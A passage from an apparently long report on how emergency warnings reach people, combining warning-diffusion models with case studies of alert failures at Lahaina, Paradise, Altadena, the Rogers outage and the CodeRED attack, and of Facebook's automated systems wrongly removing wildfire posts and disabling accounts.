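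The manual also compares two communities near Mount St. Helens in 1980. Warnings spread much faster in Toutle than in Woodland, which the manual attributes to Toutle's several warning sources, including an automatic telephone system and deputies who drove set routes with sirens. But Toutle was also closer to the blast, and 30% of its residents first learned of the eruption from what they saw, heard or felt, compared with 14% in Woodland. This may explain some of the difference in speed.

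Sorensen and Mileti tested the two-process model on the Oroville Dam emergency of February 2017, when three California counties ordered evacuations because a spillway seemed about to fail. They received questionnaires from 835 households. In Butte County, next to the dam, the model matched the spread of the warning well from about ten minutes after the order. The model's estimate of the share of people first warned informally was 39%, close to the 36.6% in the survey. The researchers had tuned the model to this event, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

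The model could not reproduce what happened before the sheriff issued the evacuation order at 4:21 p.m. Just over half the county's residents said they had received their first evacuation message before then. Some had misremembered the time, but the dam had also been in the news for five days. A model that begins at the official alert will miss people who have already worked out that they may need to leave.

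### What happens when a platform removes a post

The same equation can be used to estimate how many fewer people learn about a fire when a platform wrongly removes a post about it. Suppose 10,000 people have not received a phone alert. Each minute, a post on a popular local page reaches 0.5% of those who don't yet know about the fire, and other channels reach 0.1%. Word of mouth reaches up to another 1% of them a minute, in proportion to the share of people who already know. The platform removes the post after 10 minutes, when about 610 people know. The table gives the approximate number who know at later times, depending on what the platform does next.

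| Time since publication | Post never removed | Removed at 10 minutes, restored at 40 minutes | Removed at 10 minutes, restored at 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,770 | 2,400 | 1,520 |
| 2 hours | 6,860 | 5,880 | 3,020 |
| 4 hours | 9,450 | 9,230 | 6,510 |
| 6 hours | 9,920 | 9,880 | 8,790 |
| 7 hours | 9,970 | 9,950 | 9,510 |

If the fire arrives after two hours, the removal leaves about 3,840 more people unwarned, and restoring the post at six hours helps none of them. Restoring it after half an hour would have warned about three-quarters of them in time. By six hours, most people have heard from someone else, so over the next hour the restored post warns fewer than 200 people who would not otherwise have found out. *Warning and evacuation* (1988), an earlier review by Sorensen and Mileti, found that emergency services could usually get a warning out in three to four hours. An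 appeal that takes six hours would therefore often succeed after the warning period had ended.

The example assumes favorable conditions for the late restoration, with the old post as visible as a new one and still correct. After six hours, the evacuation zone may have changed.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how much people rely on the post. If the two rates are swapped, with other channels reaching 0.5% a minute and the post 0.1%, removing the post leaves about 510 more people unwarned after two hours, rather than 3,840. Researchers have reached very different conclusions about which case is more realistic.

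### How much social media contributes

In *Emergency Warning Dissemination in a Multiplex Social Network*, Koll, Lindell and colleagues (2023) simulated how a warning spreads among 26,363 people in Coos Bay, Oregon. They used an agent-based model, in which each simulated person follows simple rules. An official broadcast reached 6% of the people, who could then pass the warning on by phone, in person or on social media. When social media handled about a quarter of the sharing, a typical run ended with about 17,300 people warned. Without social media, only 1,630 were warned, including the 1,582 who had received the broadcast.

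This result follows from the simulation's rules, which gave each person at most a 5% chance of passing the warning on. Someone who phones or talks to neighbours at that rate tells only about 0.05 people on average, so the chain soon dies out. A social media post goes to all of a person's contacts, about 132 on average, so a few people posting can keep the warning spreading. The simulation therefore shows what happens when the official alert reaches few people and most of them keep it to themselves. If the alert reached 90% of people, as phone alerts did in the national tests, social media could add at most the remaining 10%.

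At Oroville in 2017, by contrast, social media supplied only 2.9% of first warnings in Butte County and 3.4% in the two counties downstream, which surprised Sorensen and Mileti. They caution that these were small towns and rural areas facing a slow emergency, and that people might behave differently in a city. Fewer than one in five of the households they contacted replied, and people with less education were under-represented. People may also use social media more now than they did then.

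The survey question could also have hidden some of the effect. If a woman saw the evacuation order on Facebook and rang her father, he would have reported a phone call. Removing the post would have stopped both warnings, but only hers would count as social media in the results. I still trust the survey more than the simulation on how people first hear, since it records a real evacuation, but 3% probably understates the share of all warnings that depended on a post.

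Siam and colleagues found that how quickly informal warnings spread relative to official ones depends on the type of hazard. In their simulation of the Palu tsunami, people warning one another reached 90% of residents in 13 minutes, while official channels took three hours to reach 92%. In a simulated wildfire in Mati, Greece, informal warnings took more than 18 hours to reach 90%. The researchers attribute much of the speed of the informal tsunami warnings to the strong shaking beforehand, which made people take the danger seriously. The real Mati fire spread through the area within two hours, so residents could not have depended on word of mouth alone.

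The 13-minute figure looks too optimistic. Siam and colleagues cite two surveys from the Indonesian disaster in which 25% and 46% of people said friends, relatives or neighbours had warned them. Some of the others had recognised the shaking as a warning, so the surveys don't directly contradict the simulation, but they give little reason to think informal networks reached nearly everyone. *Examination of Diffusion Patterns of Tornado Warning*, a simulation of the 2013 tornado in Moore, Oklahoma, supports the more modest claim that official and personal channels both have a considerable effect.

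### Why people want a second source

In the models so far, people count as warned once they hear the message, which leaves out the time they spend deciding whether to believe it and what to do. Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry's Protective Action Decision Model describes this process, which Koll and colleagues summarise in three stages. People first become aware of a threat because they see smoke, notice neighbours leaving or receive a message. They then "mill", meaning they work out what the threat means for them and seek confirmation. Finally, they either protect themselves or go back to what they were doing.

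Milling, or seeking more information from others before acting on a warning, is close to universal. At Oroville, more than 90% of the people who received a warning did this. In Butte County, 64% made mobile phone calls, 36% talked to someone face to face and 16% used social media. The share who used social media to check was more than five times the share who first heard through it, so removing posts is more likely to interrupt someone's checking than their first warning. Mileti told Valerie Lucus-McEwen, an emergency manager, that social media speeds up this checking.

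In Koll and colleagues' simulation, a person's confidence in a warning is the sum of their trust in each message they have received, divided by one more than the number of confirmations they want. Survivors of flash floods in India had confirmed the warning with 1.37 sources on average. With that number and the simulation's trust scores, a phone call alone gives a confidence of 0.43 ÷ 2.37, or 18%. If the person then sees a matching post on social media, confidence rises to (0.43 + 0.48) ÷ 2.37, or 38%. The person already knew about the danger, but the post doubles their confidence and, in this model, their chance of telling anyone else.

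When the researchers raised the number of confirmations people wanted from 0.07 to 2.67, the median number warned fell from 13,814 to 3,617. In Siam and colleagues' tsunami simulation, the death rate fell from 27.7% to 21.0% when the share of residents who strongly believed the warning rose from 20% to 40%. Both results suggest that doubting a warning can be nearly as harmful as not receiving it, though neither measures the effect of losing a particular post.

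Sorensen and Mileti use a separate equation for the delay between hearing a warning and leaving. The share of people who have started to leave by time *t* is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*t*² / *ab*²),

where *b* sets the typical delay and *a* adjusts how quickly people respond. Their fastest planning curve has *a* = 1 and *b* = 25 minutes, which they consider possible in theory but have never seen a community achieve. On that curve, 76% of people have set off within half an hour of being warned. If losing a source of confirmation raised *b* to 35 minutes, the figure would be 52%. Nobody has measured whether a removed post causes a delay of that size. The calculation shows only that a modest delay for each person can leave many more people at home when the fire arrives, even though everyone received the alert.

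### Incomplete alerts send people elsewhere

People would have less to look up if the first message contained what they needed to know, but fewer than one in ten WEA messages from 2012 to 2022 were complete. Many authorities still send 90-character alerts, and Sutton cites research which found that these short messages delay action.

Some alerts direct people to another channel. When flash floods threatened Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013, the National Weather Service sent a phone alert that read "Avoid flood areas. Check local media." The alert did not name the flood areas, so anyone who followed the advice needed a working second channel to find out whether their own street was in danger.

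Even a complete warning can be worded unclearly. Sutton described a study in which a significant share of people could not tell whether an "evacuation warning" or an "evacuation order" meant they should leave immediately. Los Angeles County uses both terms. Neighbouring authorities may instead use numbered levels or "Ready, Set, Go", so a person near a county line can receive warnings about the same fire in two different sets of terms.

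She blames weak requirements more than technology. An agency can gain access to IPAWS after one person takes a two-hour online course and one person shows they can send a test message. Monthly tests check whether staff can operate the software, and a message that reads "Test, Test, Test" is enough to pass. Better training would make people less dependent on social media for basic facts, though they would probably still want to confirm an order to leave home.

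### When more channels can hurt

The models mostly assume that every extra message agrees with the others. Koll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no misinformation and a single official source, which everyone understands and trusts completely. Under their confidence rule, another message can only help. But a resident who reads "leave now" in one place and "be ready to leave" in another may have more reason to wait. Siam and colleagues cite the case of residents at risk of flooding on an island in the River Thames who received conflicting official advice and came to prefer informal sources.

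The Oroville results seem to suggest that extra channels could also slow people down by giving them more to check. Butte County residents who first heard from television received an average of 2.9 further messages, compared with 1.3 for those who first heard from a friend or relative in person. People who first heard through informal sources also left earlier, at a median time of 4:15 p.m., compared with 4:47 p.m. for those who first heard through traditional channels such as television.

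But causation could run the other way, because a person who stays at home longer has more time to receive messages. Informal warnings also reached people sooner in Butte County to begin with, and a relative at the door can answer questions and offer a lift, which television cannot. To settle this, researchers would need to give similar people the same alert, vary how many consistent sources they could check, and time how long they took to decide.

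The danger of contradictory messages complicates the case for restoring removed posts. Suppose a platform restores a six-hour-old evacuation order after the county has moved the evacuation to another zone. People in the old zone may leave unnecessarily, and people in the new one may think the order does not apply to them.

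## Inquiries into warnings that did not arrive and into outages

Models of how a warning spreads start from the moment it is sent. In several of the deadliest recent US wildfires, officials sent the warning hours late or over a failing phone network. According to later reconstructions by governments, regulators and journalists, warnings failed because officials did not send them in time, the network did not carry them, or the people who received them did not notice them or did not realise they had to leave.

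Investigators can usually establish the order of events from radio recordings, call records and messages between officials. They have much more trouble working out what would have happened if a siren had sounded or an order had gone out an hour earlier. They also mostly study disasters. *Flawed emergency alert systems meant to warn residents lagged* (Keller, Lauer and colleagues, 2025) lists five earlier fires in California, Colorado and Hawaii after which reviews found problems with alerts. Fires in which alerts failed but everyone escaped attract less scrutiny, so such a list cannot show how much a failed alert adds to the death toll.

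### Lahaina, August 2023

On 8 and 9 August 2023, a fire destroyed much of Lahaina, a town on the Hawaiian island of Maui, and killed 102 people. Hawaii's attorney general commissioned the Fire Safety Research Institute to investigate, and the institute began with a timeline. Kerber and Alkonis (2024) then examined the preparations, warnings and evacuation in *Lahaina Fire Incident Analysis Report*.

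Officials knew the day would be dangerous. A National Weather Service forecaster emailed fire officials five days ahead to warn of critical fire weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Communications breakdown left authorities in the dark and residents without alerts*. On 6 August the Maui Emergency Management Agency posted on Facebook about a "serious fire and damaging wind threat". But the agency's head, Herman Andaya, was at a conference on another island when the fire broke out, and followed events through an assistant's text messages. When the assistant told him, more than five hours into the fire, that flames had reached Front Street in Lahaina, he replied that he had "better come home tomorrow".

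The fire started at 2:55 p.m. The county did not fully activate its emergency centre until 4:30 p.m., by which time the fire had overrun most of the Lahainaluna neighbourhood. The centre's staff later gave Kerber and Alkonis conflicting accounts of who had been responsible for what. Police and fire crews could still talk by radio, but on closed channels that other officials could not hear, so news of what crews were seeing took too long to reach the mayor and the emergency managers.

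#### The text alerts

In a legal complaint against four mobile carriers, Maui County said it had sent at least 14 text alerts with evacuation information. It later discovered that many people had not received them because all 21 cell towers serving Lahaina were having outages, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Cell carriers failed to report outages during the wildfires, Maui County says*. Federal law requires carriers to report such outages to 911 centres immediately. The county said the carriers had not done so, and that it would have "utilized different methods" if it had known, as quoted in CBS News' *Maui suing cellphone carriers over alerts it says people never got*. T-Mobile called the claims baseless and said it had broadcast alerts from the sites that still worked and had promptly sent the required notices.

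It is still unclear how much of the network had failed by the time people needed to leave. The timeline report, quoted by LAist, stated that residents and tourists had no cellular communication and so could not receive alerts. Kerber and Alkonis were more cautious, finding that service was "highly variable" during the fire and that 911 calls kept coming in all day. Those calls are only weak evidence of a signal in Lahaina, since the same centre answers calls from the rest of Maui.

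The firmest figures on cell outages are from the days after the fire started. All the cell sites in the area were out of service from 9 to 12 August, and 19 of the 21 were still out on 13 August, according to the FCC's *Communications Status Report for Areas Impacted by Hawaii Wildfires* (2023). The FCC cautions that the number of failed sites doesn't reliably show who has service, because neighbouring sites overlap and carriers can bring in temporary equipment. The claim that every tower failed is well supported for the day after the fire started, but much less so for the afternoon and evening when an alert could have saved someone.

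Kerber and Alkonis asked residents whether they had received a text from the county about the high winds and fire danger. Of the 71 who answered, 62 said they had not. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *New Lahaina fire investigation report finds lack of readiness and coordination* (2024) gives this as 87% of people, but the 71 had taken part in discussions with the investigators and were not a random sample. The question was also about the danger, not the evacuation messages. Some residents recalled getting nothing while the person next to them received an alert. That could happen if they used different carriers and only one carrier's cell site had failed.

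The county's claim that it had no way of knowing is open to question. Its own software could not have shown the failure, because a cell broadcast sends nothing back. But many of its firefighters and police officers found their mobile phones unreliable during the fire, and the private water-tanker drivers working with them lost contact. People working for the county therefore experienced phone problems that day, even if nobody at the emergency centre concluded that the alerts were failing too. The county also had a reason to stress what the carriers had not told it, because it was defending itself against lawsuits over its response when it blamed them.

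#### The sirens

Hawaii maintains outdoor sirens on every island, and both the state and the county could have sounded those in Lahaina. Kerber and Alkonis found no evidence that the county discussed doing so before or during the fires. Test records cast doubt on CBS News's claim that the sirens would have warned the entire population, because three of the five near the fire had been broken for months. The other two worked but needed a mobile signal to activate them, so Kerber and Alkonis think they were very likely unusable throughout the day. Even if the county had learned that its texts were failing and turned to the sirens, the same network fault would probably have prevented it from sounding them.

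Officials also had reasons to hesitate. Hawaii had mostly used the sirens for tsunamis and never for a wildfire, and a false missile alert in 2018 had made officials wary of them. Kerber and Alkonis doubt that people would have known what to do if they had heard a siren. Those who took it for a tsunami warning might have gone uphill, towards the fire. But a siren could also have prompted people to look outside or turn on a radio. Kerber and Alkonis don't conclude whether the sirens would have helped, but about two weeks later the state and county sounded local sirens for another wildfire.

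Radio might have been the best alternative. Public AM and FM stations across Maui stayed on the air, and drivers stuck in traffic on the way out of Lahaina could have heard instructions. But radio stations can only pass on what officials tell them, and the emergency centre itself had poor information about the fire.

#### Alerts that people received

Some people who did get an alert saw it scroll across the screen and could not find it again. Others thought it did not sound urgent enough. Kerber and Alkonis also found that many people refused to leave even after someone told them to, because they had seen no official notice that the danger was imminent. This fits the research on milling, and suggests that the missing texts may have delayed people who had already heard a warning from a police officer or a neighbour.

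In the parts of Lahaina without a cell signal, a social media post would have had the same trouble reaching people as the texts did. Anyone with working home internet could have read one, but many subscribers had also lost cable and landline service.

### Late decisions in Paradise and Altadena

In November 2018 the Camp Fire killed 85 people in and around Paradise, California. *Evacuations failed and 85 people died during California’s deadliest wildfire* (Jarvie, 2025) draws on the county's own review and an interview with the sheriff, Kory Honea. A fire chief radioed for the evacuation of eastern Paradise at 7:46 a.m., more than an hour after the first report of the fire. Embers were falling on the town by 8 a.m., and most residents set off before receiving any official alert. Fewer than a quarter of the town's 27,000 residents got an evacuation order by phone.

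The county had trained five people to operate its alert software. One was on holiday, another was evacuating family, and two were dispatchers answering emergency calls, which left one person to write and send dozens of alerts for the whole county. The county used a commercial program called CodeRED. The connection that should have passed its alerts to IPAWS also failed, and nobody noticed until the next day.

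The staffing and software problems were related. The county had bought the program the year before and had not practised with it enough. A second trained person might have checked whether the messages were going out, or asked the state to send them. Honea now has a team of 25 who can send alerts. They rehearse every month and check that their logins for IPAWS and social media still work. Some post to Facebook, X and Instagram while others handle phone alerts and the press, so one overloaded person no longer delays every channel.

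Honea points to the Park Fire of July 2024, when he ordered people out of Cohasset while the fire was still miles away. The fire later destroyed dozens of buildings there, but nobody died. That is encouraging, but the new team should not get all the credit for the difference, because Cohasset is tiny, its residents had hours to leave, and they remembered the fire in Paradise.

In Altadena, north-east of Los Angeles, officials had working alert software when the Eaton Fire broke out at about 6:30 p.m. on 7 January 2025, and they sent warnings and evacuation orders to areas to the east that night. Neighbourhoods west of Lake Avenue got no electronic evacuation order until 3:25 a.m., and no warning before it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘We were 100% alone’*. Keller and colleagues found that by shortly after midnight officials had ordered dozens of other neighbourhoods to leave, but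 not those west of the avenue, where people had reported burning houses more than an hour earlier. All but one of the fire's 19 deaths were in west Altadena.

At 4:31 p.m., before the fire started, a county employee working alongside the weather forecasters, Nick Vaquero, texted his boss about sending an alert to warn the foothill communities of dangerous winds. *Despite Push, Alert Not Sent to Altadena Residents Before Eaton Fire*, Firehouse's reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that Vaquero thought an early message could have reached people before they went to bed and before cell towers failed. The county replied that phone alerts are for specific threats that require immediate action, and that an early one could have confused people who might later receive an order to leave. It also pointed out that forecasters and the news media had been warning of extreme fire weather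 for days.

The county's concern about overuse has some support, because US states that send more Amber Alerts tend to have more people who turn alerts off. But Vaquero's point about timing is strong. Susan Lee Streets, who lived in west Altadena, told Keller and colleagues that her family lost power and mobile reception, then left on their own initiative at about 10 p.m. The alert reached her phone after 3 a.m. A message the previous afternoon would at least have arrived while the family had a signal, although nobody can say whether they would have acted on it.

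Other Altadena residents relied on unofficial sources. Jodi and Jeff Moreno first learned of the fire from a neighbourhood app. They couldn't tell how close the danger was, because some neighbours were leaving and others were staying. Their first official warning came at about 2:30 a.m., when someone with a bullhorn told them to evacuate. For the eight hours before that, most of their information had come from neighbours' posts. If a platform had removed those posts, no official alert would have replaced them during that time.

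### When a telephone company fails

The outage at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, was a purely technical failure. At 4:43 a.m. Eastern time on 8 July 2022, staff upgrading the network deleted a filter that limited the routing information passing between its machines. Within minutes, the central routers received more routing information than they could handle and crashed. More than 12 million customers lost service, and full recovery took until 7 a.m. the next day, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator.

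Rogers first rated the upgrade as high-risk. After the early phases went well, a risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating to "Low" for the phase that caused the outage, which let staff skip laboratory tests and extra approvals. Engineers then struggled to repair the network because they needed it to reach the broken equipment and call each other. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

All of Rogers' services ran through the same central network, so one mistake disabled several warning channels at once. Rogers could not deliver alerts to mobile phones or cable television, and most of its radio and television stations could not receive them. In London, Ontario, a Rogers radio station played recorded programmes from an MP3 player at the transmitter until early afternoon, so listeners would have heard what sounded like a working station. Three stations in Kitchener were off the air for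 only 19 minutes because they had a backup internet connection that did not depend on Rogers.

Rogers' *Response to RFIs* (2022), a filing to the regulator, lists the four alerts that its phone customers missed during the outage. All four were in Saskatchewan. One was about a dangerous person in the morning, and the other three were tornado warnings in the late afternoon. No authority elsewhere in Canada issued an alert that day. Other carriers, broadcasters, electronic road signs and lottery terminals could still show the Saskatchewan alerts, but Rogers did not tell its customers where to look.

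This list is unusually informative because it identifies the warnings issued during the outage. But it doesn't show how many Rogers customers were in the path of the tornadoes or how many received the warnings from another source, so it doesn't establish that the outage led to any injuries. The number of warnings blocked also depended on luck, since the same fault could have blocked many more on a day of severe storms in Ontario.

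The Canadian authorities were at least told that their alerts were not getting through, while Maui County says it had no such notice. Pelmorex, which runs Canada's national system for distributing alerts, heard about the outage from news reports and contacted Rogers at 9:25 a.m. It emailed the authorities that issue alerts at 10:57 a.m., more than six hours after the failure began. The email came too late for the dangerous-person alert but about seven hours before the first tornado warning.

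Rogers' masts stayed on after its central network failed, so phones remained connected to them and could not receive alerts from other carriers. For the same reason, many phones did not switch to a rival network for 911 calls, which they normally do when their own network disappears. Rogers considered turning the masts off, but with the central network down it would have had to send engineers to the sites. According to a later filing summarised in the CRTC's *General Information*, Rogers told the regulator in July 2025 that it had made all the changes Xona recommended.

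### The attack on CodeRED

CodeRED, which Butte County used during the Camp Fire, failed across the United States in November 2025. Many local authorities used it to call and text residents and to send alerts through IPAWS. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System* reports that a criminal group called INC Ransom claimed to have broken into the CodeRED provider's systems on 1 November and encrypted files on 10 November after ransom talks failed. Local governments in 15 states told residents about the attack.

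Authorities lost access to IPAWS as well as their lists of phone numbers. The City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025) told residents on 13 November that, as a precaution, IPAWS was disconnecting authorities that used CodeRED. In Nebraska, Stanton County EMA's *Local Wireless Emergency Alerts Are Unavailable* (2025) explained on 21 November that FEMA had suspended the county's certificate and would restore it once the county had moved to other software. Until then, the county could not send evacuation notices to phones itself. National Weather Service alerts, including tornado warnings, still worked.

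FEMA had good reason to be careful, since an attacker with a stolen certificate might have sent false evacuation orders, but the precaution also prevented real ones. A county with a second approved program ready could presumably have kept sending alerts. The Douglas County Sheriff's Office told residents that it could still issue IPAWS alerts after it cancelled its CodeRED contract.

The replacements varied in speed and reach. Beltrami County, Minnesota, could ask the state to send a phone alert, but this would take longer, and the county had no way to make mass phone calls. In *CodeRED Decommissioned* (Muller, 2025), the county's emergency director listed its other channels as two Facebook pages, the county website, radio, television and local media. Stanton County listed its official social media pages, sirens, and direct notice from deputies and fire crews. For weeks, a wrongly disabled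 Facebook account would therefore have been more serious than usual in these counties.

The company eventually offered customers a new version, but it restored the data from a backup made on 31 March 2025. Some accounts were missing as a result, so residents who had registered over the summer may have wrongly believed they would receive alerts. None of these notices describes anyone who came to harm, but the counties wrote them to tell residents about the disruption, and most date from its first two weeks, before anyone could have investigated its effects.

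Switching vendors does not remove every shared point of failure, because all of these programs send their phone alerts through IPAWS. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes reports of connection problems and outages in that system too.

### When platforms and cloud services go down

Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down for about six hours on 4 October 2021. By the company's account, a maintenance command had accidentally disconnected its data centres. As at Rogers, the fault also disabled the tools for repairing it, so engineers had to go to the data centres in person. A fault in Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 took about 15 hours to resolve. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 and took about three hours to restore most of that traffic.

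During the Facebook outage, a county could still send a phone alert, but residents could not discuss it in a Facebook group. An agency that hosted its evacuation map with Amazon or Cloudflare could have sent thousands of people an alert with a link that did not open during an outage. To find out whether either happened, somebody would have to compare the hours of each outage with the warnings in force at the time, as Rogers did for its own network.

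A rough calculation suggests that some overlap between outages and alerts is almost inevitable. US authorities sent about 96,000 phone alerts from 2012 to 2025, which averages about 19 a day, or five every six hours. Alerts cluster during storms and fire weather, so a given outage might coincide with none or with dozens.

In November 2026, several large US companies and federal agencies had outages within about a week. The government and the companies told the Associated Press that they had no evidence the outages were linked. The broadcast system seems to have worked during that period, since the national test on 17 November passed without reports of serious trouble. The test does not show whether the outages affected phone alerts, local alert software or social media.

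### How platform outages compare with other failures

Late decisions matter most in the accounts of Paradise and Altadena. West Altadena waited almost nine hours for an evacuation order, longer than the 2021 Facebook outage lasted. A late decision also delays warnings on every official channel, whereas a platform outage does not affect phone alerts or sirens. In Lahaina, the failure of the phone network probably mattered a great deal too, but officials were also slow to recognize how serious the fire was.

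Power cuts and cell failures are more dangerous than their frequency suggests, because the wind that spreads a fire also brings down power lines. Mistakes in running computer systems, not weather, caused the platform, cloud and telephone outages described here. If a platform goes down once a year for six hours, and residents have two hours to escape a fire, the chance that the two overlap is about 8 hours in 8,760, or 1 in 1,100, assuming they are unrelated. For a county that loses its alert software for two weeks, the chance is about 1 in 26. Neither estimate would hold if an attacker chose the day of the outage.

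On this evidence, a county that wants to save lives should first make sure that someone is always ready to send an alert, and then that at least one channel works without mains power or a phone signal. Protecting its Facebook page from an outage is a much lower priority. This ranking could understate the role of platforms, because inquiries concentrate on public agencies, utilities and phone companies. Investigators work from dispatch recordings and alert logs, which would not show that a post in a neighbourhood group had been deleted.

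Wrongful removals also differ from platform outages in that emergencies make them more likely. A wildfire prompts people to post in ways that resemble spam, but it does not make a configuration error at Facebook more likely. Emergencies also make power cuts more likely.

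## Case reports of removed posts, disabled accounts and posting limits

Most of the evidence on deleted posts comes from the people who wrote them and the journalists they contacted. These sources usually have a screenshot of the platform's notice and a rough idea of how long the gap lasted, but they rarely know why the posts were removed and almost never know who missed the warning.

### Facebook and the 2024 wildfires

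At about 2 p.m. on 8 September 2024, a fire broke out in Clearlake, a Northern California town of about 16,600 people. Lauri Hutchinson, a retired firefighter who works as a fire safety coordinator, could see the smoke from across the lake. She posted what she knew on the Facebook page of the Lake County Fire Safe Council and kept adding updates about evacuations and the fire's direction. Then a retired sheriff's deputy asked her why she had deleted the post, but it was Facebook that had removed it, along with all her updates. In a private note, Facebook accused her of seeking "likes, follows, shares or video views in a misleading way".

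Sacks (2024) told Hutchinson's story in the Washington Post report *Facebook Is Blocking Emergency Warnings As Wildfires Roar Through West*, which the Bend Bulletin (2024) reprinted in full. Sacks drew on interviews and Facebook conversations with nearly 20 residents, users and group moderators. The Post collected more than 40 examples of removed emergency posts about at least 20 fires since June and Hurricane Debby in August. Volunteers, fire and sheriff's departments, news stations and disaster charities in California and other states had all lost posts. Most of the posts linked to Watch Duty or to official sites such as those of the US Forest Service, sheriff's departments and Cal Fire, California's state fire agency. Facebook cited spam as the reason in nearly every removal notice.

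The true number of removals must be well above the 40 the Post collected, because two people alone had lost about that many posts. Hutchinson had lost at least 12 that year, and Chase Wink, who runs another fire page in the same county, had lost about 30 since 12 August.

Danilla Sands, a Watch Duty volunteer, runs Mendocino Action News, a Facebook group with 37,000 members. On 3 September a fire started beneath an overpass in the town of Ukiah, and police began closing roads and ordering evacuations. Sands posted a summary and went back to listening to the emergency radio. About half an hour later, frightened residents were messaging her to ask which neighbourhoods might be in danger, and she found that her post had been removed. A second post stayed up, but by then 35 minutes had passed. Residents also told her that the county's text alerts, which had just moved to a new app, were not working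 well.

Their messages show that people went looking for information and didn't find it. Sacks does not report that anyone was injured as a result. In Clearlake, firefighters were evacuating hundreds of people within 20 minutes of the fire's start, and the fire had displaced about 4,000 by evening. Nobody has worked out whether Hutchinson's missing updates delayed any of them.

Facebook removed hazard information even when official agencies posted it. When a fire flared up near Leadville, Colorado, in June, the Forest Service created a Facebook page for its updates. Facebook repeatedly deleted the daily posts and then suspended the page, and firefighters spent about a week testing workarounds. Kennedy (2024), in *A news outlet in Haverhill, Mass., pushes its newsletter*, describes a similar case involving a sinkhole. Facebook removed a local radio station's report about it, then removed the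 report again when the Haverhill police tried to share it. Kennedy also recalls an older wildfire case in which *The Mendocino Voice*, a Northern California news site, posted an emergency route from the sheriff's department and the post disappeared.

Meta did not explain the cause to the Post. A spokesperson, Erin McPike, said only that the company was "investigating this issue and working quickly to address it". Disaster groups believed that something had changed on Facebook in June. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 796* attributes the problem to Facebook's "AI moderation system". Automated spam detection is the most likely explanation, given the identical notices and the number of harmless links involved, but the database adds no evidence of its own. The three news reports it lists all rely on the Post's investigation.

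Users complained most about not being told when a post disappeared from public view. Hutchinson was sent a notice but learned of the removal from a reader. Such notices are of little use to people who are listening to a fire radio and not checking their account messages.

### Volunteers who stopped posting

Facebook marked several posts by Angela Oakley, a manager with the American Red Cross, as spam during Hurricane Debby. Its notices warned against "repeatedly breaking the rules", and Oakley, afraid of losing her page, told Sacks that she had "stopped sharing valuable information" during emergencies. Her fear was reasonable, because Facebook had already suspended the accounts of two people who had received too many of these warnings. She and about ten others had repeatedly contested removals without getting an answer.

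The public could easily lose more posts because penalties discourage volunteers than because platforms remove posts. Suppose 50 volunteers would each publish 100 updates in a fire season. If a platform wrongly removes 2% of them, the public loses 100 posts. If the penalties persuade just three volunteers to give up before the season starts, the public loses about 300 more. These numbers are hypothetical, but the problem is real, and no platform's statistics would reveal it because a platform cannot count posts that nobody wrote.

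Nobody knows how many volunteers give up. Oakley is the only person Sacks names who stopped. Wink and Hutchinson kept posting after dozens of removals between them, and Sands posted a replacement as soon as she noticed the gap. Reporters can find people who are still posting more easily than those who have quietly stopped, so the article probably under-represents those who quit. Even those who carried on lost time. The Forest Service's week of workarounds distracted people who were supposed to be dealing with a fire.

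### Disabled accounts

In late 2018, Facebook locked forecasters out of up to 75 National Weather Service accounts, according to Weatherboy's *Facebook Issues Continue for National Weather Service* (2018). Facebook was cracking down on fake accounts at the time. Logins, rather than the content of posts, triggered the lockouts. Forecast offices work in shifts, so several people logged in to the same account from different computers. Susan Buchanan, a spokesperson for the service, said Facebook's software treated this as a sign that no real person was behind the account.

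By 18 December the number was down to 13. But the office in Columbia, South Carolina, waited nearly three weeks to regain its page, and could not use it to warn of a severe winter storm. The same software also disabled some accounts again after Facebook restored them, presumably because the forecasters still worked in shifts. The Columbia office reminded followers that Facebook "is not always the most timely source of weather information". Weatherboy does not mention anyone who missed a warning.

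James Spann, a television forecaster in Alabama, got his accounts back much faster. At about 9 a.m. on 14 June 2024, Meta took down his Facebook profile, Facebook page and Instagram account, which together had about 1.5 million followers. Everett (2024) reported that Spann appealed to Meta publicly on X and all three accounts were back by 3:10 p.m. Spann called the takedown a mistake and credited the quick recovery to conversations with helpful people at Meta.

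It had happened to him before. AlabamaWX's *Facebook Folly*, an undated post from when Google Plus was still running, describes how he sent Facebook several emails and a photocopy of his driving licence to prove his identity. Facebook restored the account at about 10:30 the same morning, without an explanation. Both times, this well-known broadcaster reached someone who could fix the mistake within hours, whereas a federal forecast office waited weeks and the volunteers in Sacks's report never heard back. Fame probably helps, though these cases are too few to prove it.

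People were still complaining about unexplained bans in 2026. That July, Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quoted Michael McConnell, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, who wrote that people with disabled accounts often find the appeal process "opaque, impractical or unavailable". In October, Meta suspended two political accounts during live events. The protest group No Kings (2026) lost an account for hours on a national day of action, and reported that Meta said an automated system had suspended it by mistake "due to high activity". *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) describes how Angie Nixon, a Florida candidate for the US Senate, lost an Instagram page on 27 October while her campaign was posting from a rally. The page was back by early the next morning.

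Neither account carried hazard warnings, and both groups had something to gain from the publicity. But if the explanation that No Kings attributes to Meta is accurate, Meta's software in late 2026 could still disable an account for posting a lot when its followers most wanted news. The same could happen to a volunteer covering a fast-moving fire, who would also post a lot.

### How blocking one website removes thousands of posts

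In April 2024, staff at the *Kansas Reflector*, a non-profit news site that covers state politics, tried to post a link on Facebook to an opinion column that criticised the company. The link would not post, so they shared their home page instead. Within half an hour, Facebook had deleted every *Reflector* link shared over the previous four years, covering about 6,000 articles, along with everything people had written when sharing or commenting on them. The site's opinion editor gave this account in The Pitch's *‘Facebook has nuked our page’*.

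The *Reflector*'s links also stopped working on Threads and in Messenger, and its staff could not post on Instagram because their profile contained the web address. After about seven hours, Meta restored much of the material, but not the column. The next day, when the staff tried linking to copies of the column on two other websites, Facebook removed all links to both sites for about three hours.

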